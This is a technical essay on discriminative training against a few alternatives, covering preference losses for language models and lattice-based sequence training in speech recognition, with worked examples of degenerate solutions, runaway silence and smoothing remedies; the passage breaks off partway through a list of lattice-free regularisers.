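# Discriminative training against a few alternatives: how it degenerates and how smoothing helps

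## What a loss over a few alternatives measures and what it leaves free

Discriminative training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number, called the loss, that depends on how the right output scores relative to other outputs rather than on how probable it is in itself. Speech researchers have trained recognisers this way since the late 1980s, and machine translation researchers later adopted the method. Since 2023, many developers of language models have used a version of it to teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

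The loss usually compares the right output with only a few others, such as a list of likely transcripts, a handful of sampled words, or a single rejected answer. It leaves out everything else the model could produce, so training can reach a degenerate solution, a setting of the parameters with a very low loss but bad outputs. The common fix, smoothing, adds a second term to the loss, in most cases the likelihood of the right output.

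### Scores, probabilities and the normaliser

A model of this kind works with scores. Given an input, such as a recording or a question, it assigns a number s(y) to a possible output y, and a higher number means a better fit. The units are arbitrary. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, point out that nobody can simply combine the scores of two separately trained models, and that the only consistent way to calibrate them is to turn the scores of all possible outputs into probabilities. (They write of energies, which are scores with the sign reversed.) The usual conversion, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

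p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Z, where Z = the sum of exp(s(y′)) over every possible output y′

Z is the full normaliser because it sums over every output. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the right output's probability under this normaliser. A probability of 1 gives a cross-entropy of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Since Z contains every score, cross-entropy rises whenever any wrong output takes probability from the right one. LeCun and colleagues show that the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, pushes every output's score down in proportion to that output's current probability. It also pushes the right output's score up, by more than it pushes that score down.

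Many discriminative losses keep this formula and shorten the sum. The outputs that remain in it are the alternative set, and the shortened sum is a restricted normaliser. Take a set of two, the right output A and a wrong output B. The negative logarithm of A's share of the restricted sum simplifies to

log(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))) = log(1 + p(B)/p(A))

Both probabilities in that ratio are divided by the same Z, so Z cancels, and the scores of all other outputs drop out with it. The loss depends only on the margin s(A) − s(B). LeCun and colleagues call this the log loss and note that full cross-entropy reduces to it when there are only two outputs. The pair loss therefore omits nothing for a yes-or-no classifier, but for a model that writes sentences it ignores the scores of almost all possible outputs.

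A loss on unnormalised scores still has to compare outputs, because one that only raises the right output's score has a trivial optimum in which every output scores equally well. LeCun and colleagues deliberately produced this collapse by training a small pair of networks with such a loss to learn the square of a number from 200 examples. Within nine passes through the data, the scores were essentially flat. The same networks learned the function once the loss also lowered the scores of wrong answers. Cross-entropy also avoids the collapse, but it has other limits. In speech recognition, researchers usually compute it for each short frame of sound, which leaves out the pronunciation lexicon and the language model. On preference data, it doesn't use the rejected answer.

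### Why the alternative set is small

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10^94 different answers of just 20 tokens, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

How bad this is depends on the model's structure. LeCun and colleagues sort normalisers into five grades of difficulty, from sums of a few terms to sums that nobody can compute or approximate well. Speech recognition is somewhere in the middle. The number of word sequences grows exponentially with length, but the sequences share pieces, so an algorithm can add up all the paths through a graph without listing them. But the usual graph, which Wiesler, Golik and colleagues (2015) describe in *Investigations on Sequence Training of Neural Networks*, is a lattice that holds only the most likely word sequences for an utterance. Even a very dense lattice contains only a fraction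 of the competing sound classes at any moment, which is known as lattice sparseness. The scores of the absent classes do not affect the loss.

Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they normalise one token at a time, over 50,000 terms, and multiply the results. Computing the probability of any given answer, and so its cross-entropy, therefore takes little work. A term that ranges over all the other answers is still infeasible to compute. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, wanted such a term and judged it intractable. They write that even sampling extra answers to approximate it is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. Even in the tiny square-function experiment, cross-entropy needed the gradient at 20 candidate answers per step, while a loss that contrasts the right answer with the best-scoring wrong one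 needed it at two.

LeCun and colleagues were not much troubled by the omission. They reasoned that if the search procedure that produces the model's outputs never reaches some wrong answer, that answer's score does no harm, and pushing it down wastes computation. This seems right for a loss that picks, at every step, the wrong answer that the current model scores highest. It is less convincing when the alternatives come from a list made in advance or from a different model, because the search used after training can then reach answers that training never compared. Researchers call alternatives on-policy if they come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from an older or different source.

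### Four outputs

Let there be only four outputs. A is right, B is the one wrong output in the alternative set, and C and D are unseen. Two models spread their probability like this:

| | A (right) | B (contrasted) | C (unseen) | D (unseen) | Pair loss | Cross-entropy | Pair loss + 0.1 × cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.263 | 0.131 | 0.00995 | 0.51 | 0.061 |
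| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0899 | 0.00995 | 4.61 | 0.470 |

In both models A is a hundred times as probable as B, so the pair loss is log 1.01, or 0.00995, in both. But Model 1 produces A, the right output, 60% of the time, while Model 2 produces A 1% of the time and C 90% of the time. Dividing Model 1's probabilities for A and B by 60 and giving the rest to C and D produces Model 2. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair does not change the loss, and Guo and colleagues call this freedom likelihood underdetermination. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), another paper on training from preferences, similarly observes that whole models can improve the same preference objective while redistributing their probability in very different ways.

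Cross-entropy differs between the two rows, and adding a small amount of it is enough to make the combined loss differ too. The last column adds 0.1 times the cross-entropy to the pair loss. Wiesler and colleagues instead use a weighted average, with 0.1 on the cross-entropy and 0.9 on the discriminative loss. The totals here would then be 0.060 and 0.469, so the choice hardly matters with a cross-entropy weight this small, though it does with larger weights.

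### What moves a model to the bad solution

The table compares two finished models. It does not show that training would turn the first into the second, and in the simplest setting training would not do so.

If every output had its own score, which a training step could change without changing the others, a gradient step on the pair loss would raise s(A), lower s(B) by the same amount and leave s(C) and s(D) unchanged. A's probability would rise from any starting point and approach 1 with enough steps. (From Model 1, a step of size 1 would raise it from 0.600 to about 0.602.) *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports something close to this in practice. One gradient step on a single preference pair made the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with a negligible effect on unrelated responses. The paper suggests that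 when the preferred response becomes less likely, spillover between training examples may be the cause.

Such spillover can happen because the same parameters produce all the scores. A single shared weight w is enough to break the guarantee. Let A's score be w and B's score 2w, and fix C's score at −0.105 and D's at −2.41. At w = 0 the four probabilities are 0.334, 0.334, 0.301 and 0.030. The margin is w − 2w = −w, so the pair loss falls only if w falls. Lowering w lowers both scores, B's twice as fast as A's. When w reaches −4.61, the pair loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.00995, and the probabilities are those of Model 2.

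Smoothing stops this decline but does not reverse it. If the loss includes 0.1 times the cross-entropy, w settles near −2.3, where A has a probability of about 0.09. This is nine times its probability under Model 2 but still far below its initial 0.334. Training on cross-entropy alone would have barely changed w.

In a real language model, the shared quantities are internal representations, the vectors from which the model computes its scores. The preferred answer's probability can fall while the preference loss improves, which is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to pairs whose two answers have similar representations. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a related condition for a single gradient step.

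Sharing also helps, and small sets of alternatives would hardly ever work without it. LeCun and colleagues ask how many wrong answers a loss must explicitly push down before the scores take the right shape. If the scores can vary freely at every point, the loss must push down a great many. A less flexible model needs fewer, because pushing down one wrong answer also pushes down its neighbours, but it is less able to reach the right shape. The free-score model is safe for A only because it learns nothing about C or D from the comparison.

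The loss can also miss a probable wrong output because its alternatives are out of date. A set drawn from the model at the start of training contains the wrong outputs that were probable then. If C later becomes the most probable output, a fresh set would include it and the next step would lower its probability, but the old set omits it, so C keeps its probability. Wiesler and colleagues generated their lattices once and used them throughout training. They warn that the mismatch between loss and recognition errors grows as the model moves away from the one that generated the lattices, especially with optimisers that update the model often.

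An unbalanced loss can do harm even when each output's score can change independently. The pair loss raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B equally, so the side effects on C and D cancel. They no longer cancel if the loss only lowers B. For example, if A, B, C and D start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, a small gradient step that lowers the log-probability of B also lowers the probability of A and raises that of C, which was already the most likely output. Every practical system has shared parameters, but staleness and imbalance depend on the method, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the other.

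### A margin with no best value

The pair loss has a second weakness, which would remain even if the alternative set held every output. The loss log(1 + exp(−m)) keeps falling as the margin m grows and never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimizes it. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the argument for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights puts every training example on the right side of the boundary. Multiplying those weights by a factor t also multiplies every margin by t, so the loss tends to zero as t increases but does not reach it at any finite t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary linear regression, where the squared error has finite minimizers.

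Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that in this situation the loss after t steps of gradient descent shrinks like 1/t, while the length of the weight vector grows like log t. The vector's direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, but for almost all datasets the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t. The endless growth of the weights can be useful for a classifier, because its decisions depend only on the direction, which is still improving when the loss is already tiny. The probabilities get worse, however, because a new example on the wrong side of the boundary adds more loss as the weight vector grows. The validation loss, measured on examples held back from training, can therefore rise while the decisions get no worse.

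This weakness and the neglect of unseen outputs can occur separately. Full cross-entropy constrains every output, yet Soudry and colleagues include it among the losses with no finite minimum on separable data. It can approach zero, though, only if the right output's probability approaches 1. The hinge loss, the standard loss of support vector machines, drops to zero once the margin reaches a fixed size, so it doesn't reward increasing the margin further. On a pair, however, it still constrains only the difference between two scores. The logistic pair loss has both weaknesses. In the example with the shared weight, the margin could grow for ever, and A's probability approached zero as it did.

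The pair loss makes smaller updates as A becomes more probable relative to B. The strength of each update is p(B)/(p(A) + p(B)), which is 0.5 when the two outputs are equally probable and about 0.01 in either row of the table. Guo and colleagues see this as part of the problem in preference training. Once the preferred answer is much more probable than the other, the updates become very small regardless of the absolute probabilities, so if the preferred answer has become less probable during training, the loss does little to raise its probability again.

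### Overfitting and faulty rewards

Overfitting can look much like a degenerate solution, because in both cases the training loss falls while results get worse. An overfitted model has a higher loss on new examples than on its training examples, so computing the same loss on held-out examples exposes the problem. A degenerate solution may not have that gap. Model 2 would have a pair loss of 0.00995 on new pairs of the same kind, and training on more such pairs would not help it. Exposing this failure requires a different measure, such as the cross-entropy under the full normaliser, or reading what the model produces.

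*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) shows how little a held-out comparison can reveal. It reports training a model on each of two preference datasets and tracking the likelihoods on 100 held-out pairs from each. The likelihood curves looked very similar, but performance on a separate benchmark, MixEval-Hard, was completely different. The paper's explanation is that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between winning and losing outputs, and that most of the differences in one dataset bore on quality, while many in the other may not have. Strictly, this problem comes from what the pairs contain, while Model 2's comes from what they omit, but held-out pairs would not reveal either problem.

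A model that exploits a faulty reward has yet another problem. Its reward function, often a second model fitted to human judgements, gives a high value to a bad output, and training leads the model to produce that output. A better reward function would fix this. In Model 2, by contrast, the judgement that A is better than B is correct, and the loss assigns no value to C.

The failures of training against a few alternatives overlap somewhat with reward hacking. Guo and colleagues describe the odd outputs of preference-trained models as reward hacking without a reward model, because the preference loss implicitly defines a reward for every answer, including those outside the data. Reward models also usually learn from pairs with the same logistic loss, and their scores become unreliable on answers unlike those in their training data. Some faulty rewards may therefore come from comparing too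 few alternatives.

### Kinds of remedy

Mixing in the likelihood of the right output ties its probability to the full normaliser, as the last column of the table illustrates. Another approach is to widen the set. Guo and colleagues group all unlabelled answers into a single extra one, whose probability is whatever the labelled answers leave over (0.394 for Model 1 and 0.990 for Model 2 in the toy case). One can also refresh the set by drawing new alternatives from the current model, which requires running it repeatedly during training. Razin and colleagues instead discard pairs whose two answers are so alike inside the model that training lowers the probability of both. With a bounded loss such as the hinge, widening a gap that is already wide enough no longer reduces the loss. A penalty can also keep the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy of itself from before this stage of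 training. The penalty has to cover outputs beyond the compared pair, because direct preference optimisation, the best-known preference method, has a reference model in its loss and still leaves the log-probabilities of both answers free to shift by the same amount.

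## Speech recognition: runaway silence and frame smoothing

Speech researchers were among the first to describe in detail how a restricted normaliser can ruin a model. *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2013) reported that networks trained against lattices could turn into "runaway" models. The researchers needed several workarounds to get reasonable results, and took this as a sign that the lattices were too sparse. One workaround, mixing some frame-by-frame cross-entropy into the loss, has forerunners going back to 1988. These recognisers are long out of date, but their loss is simple enough that we can follow the failure step by step.

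### Frames, states and lattices

A recogniser of this kind cuts a recording into frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and describes the sound of each frame with a few dozen numbers. It models each speech sound, in the context of its neighbours, as a short chain of states, typically three. Silence has its own states. There are too many context-dependent states to train separately, so similar ones share parameters, which leaves a few thousand classes called senones. The largest network in *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2013) distinguished 8,859 senones.

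The acoustic model scores every state at every frame. In older systems each state had a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities that gives p(o|s), the density of the sound o in state s. Later systems use a neural network whose softmax gives y(s), the probability of state s given the sound. Dividing y(s) by the overall frequency of the state gives a score that can replace p(o|s). A lexicon links the states to words, a language model gives the probability of each word sequence, and the recogniser searches for the sequence with the best combined score. Quality is usually measured by the word error rate, the number of substituted, omitted and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken, and all error figures in this section are word error rates.

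Frame-level cross-entropy trains the network to pick the right state at each frame. The labels come from a forced alignment, in which the recogniser fits the known transcript to the recording. Maximum mutual information (MMI) training works on whole utterances instead. For a recording O with the transcript W, it raises

F = log [ p(O|W)^κ P(W) / (sum over W′ of p(O|W′)^κ P(W′)) ]

Here P(W) is the language model's probability for the words, and κ, the acoustic scale, is a constant of around 0.1 that shrinks the acoustic log-scores. Despite its name, the criterion is the log-probability of the right transcript given the recording, as Woodland and Povey explained in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition* (2000). This holds as long as the language model stays fixed, which it nearly always did. If the sum covered every possible word sequence, F would be the negative cross-entropy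 of whole transcripts, and its highest possible value would be zero.

For a large vocabulary, computing the full sum would take a recognition pass over all the training data at every iteration, which Woodland and Povey considered too much computation. Earlier work had used lists of the N best transcripts, but for a long sentence such a list holds only a very small fraction of the probable alternatives. A lattice holds many more. Its nodes are moments at which a word may end, its arcs are words spoken between two such moments, and every route from start to finish is an alternative transcript. In a later textbook chapter, *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, Yu and Deng mention a lattice with 6,974 nodes and 211,846 arcs for a 7.5-second recording. Yet even the densest lattices that were practical to build referred to only about 3% of the senones, which would be some 270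 out of 8,859.

### Smoothing before neural networks

Woodland and Povey trained Gaussian-mixture recognisers on 68 hours of telephone conversations. Two iterations of MMI lowered the test error from 46.0% to 43.7%, but a third raised it to 44.1%. They found that improving the criterion past a certain point made the test results worse.

One of their solutions was an objective that gave MMI a weight of 0.8 and likelihood a weight of 0.2. This is a version of the H-criterion, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had proposed in 1988. H is the weight of the MMI term, so H = 1 means pure MMI and H = 0 means pure maximum likelihood. With the combined objective, the error settled at 43.7% by the fifth iteration, which was no better than stopping pure MMI at the right moment. But the parameters had moved much less. The combined objective kept 90% of the Gaussian means within 0.1 standard deviations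 of their likelihood-trained values, compared with 0.25 for an equally accurate pure MMI model.

A year later Povey and Woodland, in *Improved Discriminative Training Techniques for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, varied the weight on MMI and trained for eight iterations. On one test set, maximum likelihood gave 46.6%, pure MMI gave 44.3%, an MMI weight of 0.9 or 0.8 gave 44.0%, and a weight of 0.5 gave 44.9%. Smoothing made it safer to keep training but barely improved the recogniser's accuracy.

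In a Gaussian-mixture recogniser, the likelihood is the probability density of the recording given the correct transcript. Unlike the cross-entropy used in later work, it does not compare that transcript with any other. It still constrains the absolute scores, because a density that rises for some sounds has to fall for others.

Woodland and Povey also changed how much weight the competing transcripts received. Recognisers normally scale up the language model, which tends to give a single path through the lattice almost all the weight in the sum. Scaling down the acoustic scores by κ instead keeps the same best path but leaves several paths with similar weights. With this change, the average number of states with more than a 1% share of the sum at a given frame rose from 1.63 to 8.16. In an experiment with 18 hours of training data, two iterations of MMI lowered the error from 50.6% to 49.9%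 with acoustic scaling but raised it to 51.3% without. The lattices contained thousands of alternatives in either case, so a loss can have many alternatives available but effectively compare only a few.

Smoothing mattered much more for another criterion. Minimum phone error training, which Povey and Woodland, in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, introduced in 2002, aims at the errors themselves. It gives every transcript in the lattice an accuracy, roughly the number of correct phones (speech sounds) minus the number of inserted ones, and raises the average accuracy, weighted by the probability of each transcript within the lattice. These are the results on the 68 hours, where τ is the amount of smoothing:

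| | Training criterion | Training speech, lattices and unigram model used in training | Training speech, full recognition with a bigram model | Test speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 41.8% | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| Minimum phone error, τ = 0 | 0.80 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| Minimum phone error, τ = 25 | 0.81 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| Minimum phone error, τ = 100 | 0.77 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

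Without smoothing, the criterion improved from 0.66 to 0.80, but the test error rose by four points. Ordinary overfitting explains only part of this, because much of the model's gain disappeared even on the training recordings. Under the training conditions, the unsmoothed model made about a third fewer errors than the likelihood-trained one. On the same recordings, with a normal search and a bigram language model (which predicts each word from the one before), its error rate was less than a point lower.

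Povey and Woodland attribute the loss to the change of language model, since training used a unigram model, which ignores the preceding words. The evidence suggests that the transcripts left out of the lattices were not the cause. For the smoothed model with τ = 50, searching only the lattice with a bigram model gave 20.7% and a full search gave 20.6%, so allowing other transcripts did not hurt that model. Povey and Woodland did not report the same comparison for the unsmoothed model.

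I-smoothing, the remedy in the table, adds τ imaginary data points to the statistics of each Gaussian, with the mean and variance that maximum likelihood would have chosen. For MMI, the update of a Gaussian's mean becomes

μ = (x_num − x_den + D·μ_old + τ·μ_ML) / (n_num − n_den + D + τ)

Each n is a weighted count of frames, and each x is a weighted sum of the data in those frames. Statistics labelled num come from the correct transcript, those labelled den come from the lattice, and the constant D slows the update. If τ is 100 and the other terms below the fraction line add up to 100, the likelihood estimate gets half the weight in the new mean, but if they add up to 10,000, it gets about 1%. Gaussians with little data therefore stay close to their maximum likelihood estimates, while those with plenty follow the discriminative criterion. In 2003, Povey, Gales and colleagues described the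 same step in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation* as a prior, a starting belief about each Gaussian's parameters, centred on the likelihood estimates.

I-smoothing helped MMI modestly, lowering its error from 41.8% to 41.4% on 265 hours of speech. Povey and Woodland note in their slides for *Minimum Phone Error* (2002) that it did not help on some tasks. On the same 265 hours, smoothed minimum phone error training reached 40.8%, compared with 45.6% for maximum likelihood. The H-criterion, which uses one fixed weight for all parameters, had not lowered the error on Povey and Woodland's large training sets.

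### The error signal and the missing state

Neural networks learn from an error signal, which gives the direction and strength of the push each training step applies to each output. Veselý and colleagues derive this signal for MMI in a few steps, as do Yu and Deng. The derivation starts with how F changes when the acoustic log-score of state r at frame t rises slightly.

The part of F above the fraction line follows a single path, the states s_1, s_2 and so on of the forced alignment. Its logarithm therefore changes at the rate κ if r is the correct state s_t, and does not change otherwise. Below the line, a higher score for r increases the weight of every lattice path that passes through r at that frame. The logarithm of the sum changes at the rate κ times the share of the total weight that those paths hold. This share is the denominator occupancy γ_t(r). Subtracting gives

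error signal = κ × (1[r = s_t] − γ_t(r))

where the indicator 1[r = s_t] is 1 for the correct state and 0 for all others. The network's softmax also contains a normaliser, but it shifts all states at a frame by the same amount, and the signals at a frame sum to zero, so it drops out. The formula therefore applies directly to the network's raw outputs.

Cross-entropy has almost the same signal, 1[r = s_t] − y_t(r), except that y_t(r) is a probability over all the senones, while γ_t(r) is a share among the states in the lattice.

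If the correct state has an occupancy of 0.9, the error signal, in units of κ, pushes its score up by 0.1 and pushes its competitors down by 0.1 in total. As training succeeds, the occupancy approaches 1 and the push shrinks toward 0. But if the lattice does not contain the correct state at that frame, its occupancy is 0 and the push is 1.0, ten times as strong. Raising the state's score does not weaken the push, because the lattice is fixed and the occupancy will be 0 on every later pass. The fraction in F is also no longer a probability, because the correct path appears in the numerator but not the denominator, so F has no upper limit.

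Silence is the class most often affected. According to Yu and Deng, it is common in the forced alignment but likely to be missing from the lattice. On each frame where this happens, training pushes the score of silence up at full strength. Because all frames share the network's parameters, the score of silence also rises on frames of speech. The error signal could correct this only if the lattice included silence at those frames. If the lattice has only words there, the signal for silence is 0 − 0 = 0. With every pass, the recogniser labels more frames as silence. Yu and Deng call these runaway silence frames. The words that those frames belonged to disappear from the transcript, so deletion errors rise.

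### Silence arcs, frame rejection and frame smoothing

The most direct repair, used by Su and colleagues, is to add artificial silence arcs to the denominator lattices, one between each pair of nodes that a word arc connects. Silence is then an alternative to each word over the same stretch of sound. Yu and Deng show results for 300 hours of training data and a fairly high learning rate (large training steps). The network deteriorated in the first pass through the data without the arcs, but when they were added, the error dropped sharply in that pass and then stayed fairly stable.

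Veselý and colleagues independently found the problem of missing states. When they trained with MMI on 110 hours of speech, the test error began to rise after two passes. The odd gradient values came from utterances whose lattices lacked the correct transcript. Although 78% of the affected frames were in stretches of less than half a second, each had an occupancy of zero and so an unusually large gradient. They left these frames out of the gradient. This frame rejection removed 2.5% of the training data and made the training stable, and nearly all of the improvement came on calls that were less like the training data.

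Yu and Deng report a belief that adding the reference transcript to the lattice works better than dropping frames. Veselý and colleagues give a good reason for caution. The reference may be missing because the search overlooked it, the sound fits the model badly, or the human transcriber made a mistake. They consider adding it reasonable only in the first case. If the transcript is wrong, adding it would train the network towards words that nobody said, whereas dropping the frames only loses data.

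Frame smoothing leaves the lattice alone and changes the loss:

J = (1 − H) × frame cross-entropy + H × sequence loss

As in the H-criterion, H multiplies the discriminative term. Yu and Deng recommend a ratio of frame loss to sequence loss between 1:4 and 1:10, which puts H between 0.80 and 0.91 and the weight on cross-entropy between 0.20 and 0.09. They credit frame smoothing with lowering the error rate by 0.6 percentage points, or about 4% of the errors, and say it makes the choice of learning rate less critical. Wiesler and colleagues give cross-entropy a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to a ratio of 1:9.

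The acoustic scale complicates such comparisons. If κ is 0.1 and H is 4/5, the sequence loss can push a state up by at most 0.08, while cross-entropy can push it up by as much as 0.20. Some implementations, including that of Veselý and colleagues, leave κ out of the gradient and make up for it in the learning rate. With the same H, the limits would then be 0.80 for the sequence loss and 0.20 for cross-entropy.

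The three remedies act at different places. Take two frames whose lattices contain no silence. On the first, silence is correct and the network gives it a probability of 0.95. On the second, someone is speaking, but silence has already crept up to 0.30. With κ = 0.1, these are the pushes on the score of silence, assuming that the added arcs give silence an occupancy of 0.9 on the first frame and 0.2 on the second:

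| | Frame of silence | Frame of speech |
|---|---|---|
| MMI alone | +0.10 | 0 |
| MMI with frame rejection | 0 | 0 |
| MMI with silence arcs | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| MMI with frame smoothing at 1:4 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

Frame rejection removes the persistent upward push on silence but does nothing to lower silence on the speech frame. Silence arcs remove the push and also lower silence on that frame. Smoothing barely reduces the upward push, but it adds a downward push on the speech frame that strengthens as silence becomes more probable there. Smoothing also applies to every senone, whereas silence arcs add the silence states and leave most other unseen states unchanged.

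This difference matters because the lattice can fail to constrain a network even when it contains every correct state. As in the pair loss, a shift common to all the compared scores cancels. Every path passes through exactly one state at each frame, so F stays the same if training lowers the scores of all 270 or so senones in a lattice by the same amount at some frame. The other 8,600 senones then score higher relative to those in the lattice, and a new search can choose them. The frame cross-entropy would change immediately in response to such a shift.

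### What the lattice does not explain

Yu and Deng write that networks deteriorated quickly even with repaired lattices. The sequence criterion kept improving while the frame accuracy, the share of frames at which the network alone picks the right state, dropped sharply. Su and colleagues, including Yu, had attributed this to sparse lattices, but Yu and Deng say that sparseness is probably not the only reason. They point out that the space of sequences has many more dimensions than the space of single frames, so the probabilities a network learns for sequences are more likely to fit only the training data.

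A falling frame accuracy is compatible with both explanations. So is the success of smoothing, since frame cross-entropy constrains the unseen senones and also overfits less. Yu and Deng mention that L1 and L2, the standard penalties on large weights, did not help, which counts against a simple overfitting explanation. But such penalties can fail for many reasons, so this result is not conclusive.

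There is better evidence that the choice of alternatives matters, whatever the mechanism. Yu and Deng summarise an experiment in which Su and colleagues ran sequence training twice, each time starting from the same network, which had an error of 16.2%. The error fell to 15.8% with lattices from an older Gaussian-mixture system and to 14.1% with lattices from the network itself. The older system's lattices are off-policy, and using them lost most of the possible gain. The best result, 13.5%, came from a slightly better network that supplied both the starting point and the lattices.

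Rebuilding the lattices during training helped less. Veselý and colleagues saw a small gain from rebuilding them after the first pass, but no further gain from doing so again after the second. Woodland and Povey had earlier found no benefit from new lattices with Gaussian-mixture models. If stale lattices were the main cause of the trouble, one would expect larger gains, although a network that takes small enough steps may never move far from its original lattices.

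The results of Wiesler and colleagues are the hardest to account for with any single explanation. They merged the correct transcript into every lattice, so no correct path was missing. The error with MMI still rose quickly, and they got an improvement only by combining frame rejection with cross-entropy smoothing. But a merged transcript can still have little weight. Their rejection rule dropped frames on which the correct state had an occupancy below one in a million, which removed about 5% of the data. On such frames the push is almost as strong as for a missing state, though it can die away once the score has risen far enough.

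Minimum phone error training should be immune to this, and theirs was not. Its error signal multiplies κ by the occupancy of the state, and then by the difference between the average accuracy of the paths through that state and the average accuracy of all paths. A missing state has an occupancy of zero, so it gets no push at all. (This would explain why Veselý and colleagues used frame rejection only for MMI and a close variant of it.) But when Wiesler and colleagues trained with this criterion and without smoothing, the network deteriorated as fast as it had with MMI. With Rprop, an optimiser that updates the network only once per pass through the data, the decline was slower but still began after two passes:

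| Six-layer network, trained on 50 hours | Development error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Frame cross-entropy only | 18.5% | 24.6% |
| Minimum phone error, unsmoothed, best point before the decline | 18.1% | 24.3% |
| Minimum phone error with 0.1 cross-entropy | 17.5% | 23.3% |

Smoothing thus accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 points gained on the test set. Missing states cannot cause a runaway push with this criterion, so something else must have harmed the unsmoothed network. The unseen senones and overfitting to sequences are both plausible causes, but the experiment does not separate them.

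Kingsbury and colleagues, and Veselý and colleagues, had trained networks on lattices without cross-entropy smoothing and had not reported the same collapse. On 300 hours of telephone speech, Veselý and colleagues reduced the error from 20.0% to 18.8% with MMI and to 18.5% with minimum phone error. Wiesler and colleagues also do not know why their own results differed. They suspect the decoder, the program that searches for the best transcripts and writes the lattices. The other two groups used a decoder that searches a graph compiled in advance, while the one Wiesler and colleagues used builds its search space during the search. They call for further analysis.

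Wiesler and colleagues' own lattices lend the guess some support. At first, the lattices were full of short word fragments with a catch-all "garbage" pronunciation, and sequence training mostly taught the network to distinguish the right state from a sound class that the final recogniser did not use. A smaller network with a starting test error of 28.5% did not improve with these lattices. After they removed the fragments, minimum phone error training lowered the error to 27.4%, but tiny words such as "I", "a" and "um" still dominated the lattices. Building the lattices with a four-gram language model, which predicts each word from the three before it, removed many of these words and lowered the error to 26.8%.

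That last step contradicts the older advice to weaken the language model so that more competitors enter the comparison. Michel, Schlüter and Ney (2019), in *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR*, later found a similar pattern on telephone speech. MMI with a unigram model raised a network's error from 14.4% to 15.2%, while a four-gram model gave 14.3%. On broadcast speech and podcasts, a bigram model worked best. More competitors evidently help only if they resemble mistakes the recogniser is likely to make.

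Cross-entropy smoothing remained in use without an agreed explanation. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019) describes a recogniser for read English speech trained with a smoothing factor of 0.1 and early stopping, and gives preventing overfitting as the reason. By then researchers could test the sparseness explanation more directly by training without a lattice. Michel and colleagues found that, with a low acoustic scale, the share of frames classified as silence grew during lattice-free training but stayed constant with lattices.

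## Speech recognition without lattices: a test of the sparseness explanation

If missing alternatives caused the lattice-trained networks to fail, a loss that sums over every alternative should prevent the failure. In 2016, Povey, Peddinti and colleagues showed in *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* how to approximate the full sum closely at every training step. Their networks did not collapse, but they still overfitted. Later experiments showed that silence can dominate a recogniser's output even when the sum is complete.

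### How to sum over everything

The forward-backward algorithm makes the sum possible. It goes through a recording frame by frame and keeps one number for each state of a graph, the total weight of all partial paths that end there. For the next frame, it multiplies these numbers by the weights of the outgoing transitions and adds up the results for each state they lead to. A second pass runs backward, and the two passes together give the occupancy of every state at every frame. The amount of computation grows with the number of transitions times the number of frames, however many paths there are.

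Povey and colleagues therefore made the graph as small as they could. They replaced the word-level language model with one that predicts each phone from up to three previous phones. They also used one denominator graph for all utterances, whereas lattice training needs a separate lattice for each. For 300 hours of telephone calls from the Switchboard corpus, the graph had about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions. Yu and Deng's example lattice has almost as many transitions for one 7.5-second recording.

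The network produced scores every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10, which cut the number of steps to a third. Povey and colleagues also shortened the chain of states so that a path could get through a phone in one frame instead of the usual minimum of three. They trained on pieces of about 1.5 seconds, or 50 steps, so one pass over a piece handles about 11 million transitions. A graphics processor (GPU) can do this for many pieces in parallel, and computing the denominator took less than 20% of the training time.

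The graph also contains paths with silence on frames of speech, so the error signal can lower the score for silence there, which it could not do with the sparse lattices. The sum is still not quite complete, because the phone language model gives zero probability to any three-phone sequence that is absent from its training data. Kaldi's *'Chain' models*, the documentation of the toolkit that implements the method, explains that a correct path might contain such a sequence, and the objective could then increase without bound, just as it can when a lattice lacks the correct state. The developers prevent this by deleting every correct path that the denominator graph does not allow. In the very rare cases where no path is left, they discard that piece of the recording, much as frame rejection discards frames.

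### Three regularisers

Povey and colleagues started from random parameters, with no cross-entropy training first. To limit overfitting, they used a smaller network than for cross-entropy and added three regularisers, which are terms or changes that restrain what the network can learn:

- A second output layer, with its own copy of the last hidden layer, learns by frame cross-entropy. The cross-entropy has a weight of 0.1 and the MMI objective a weight of 1. This layer is not needed after training.
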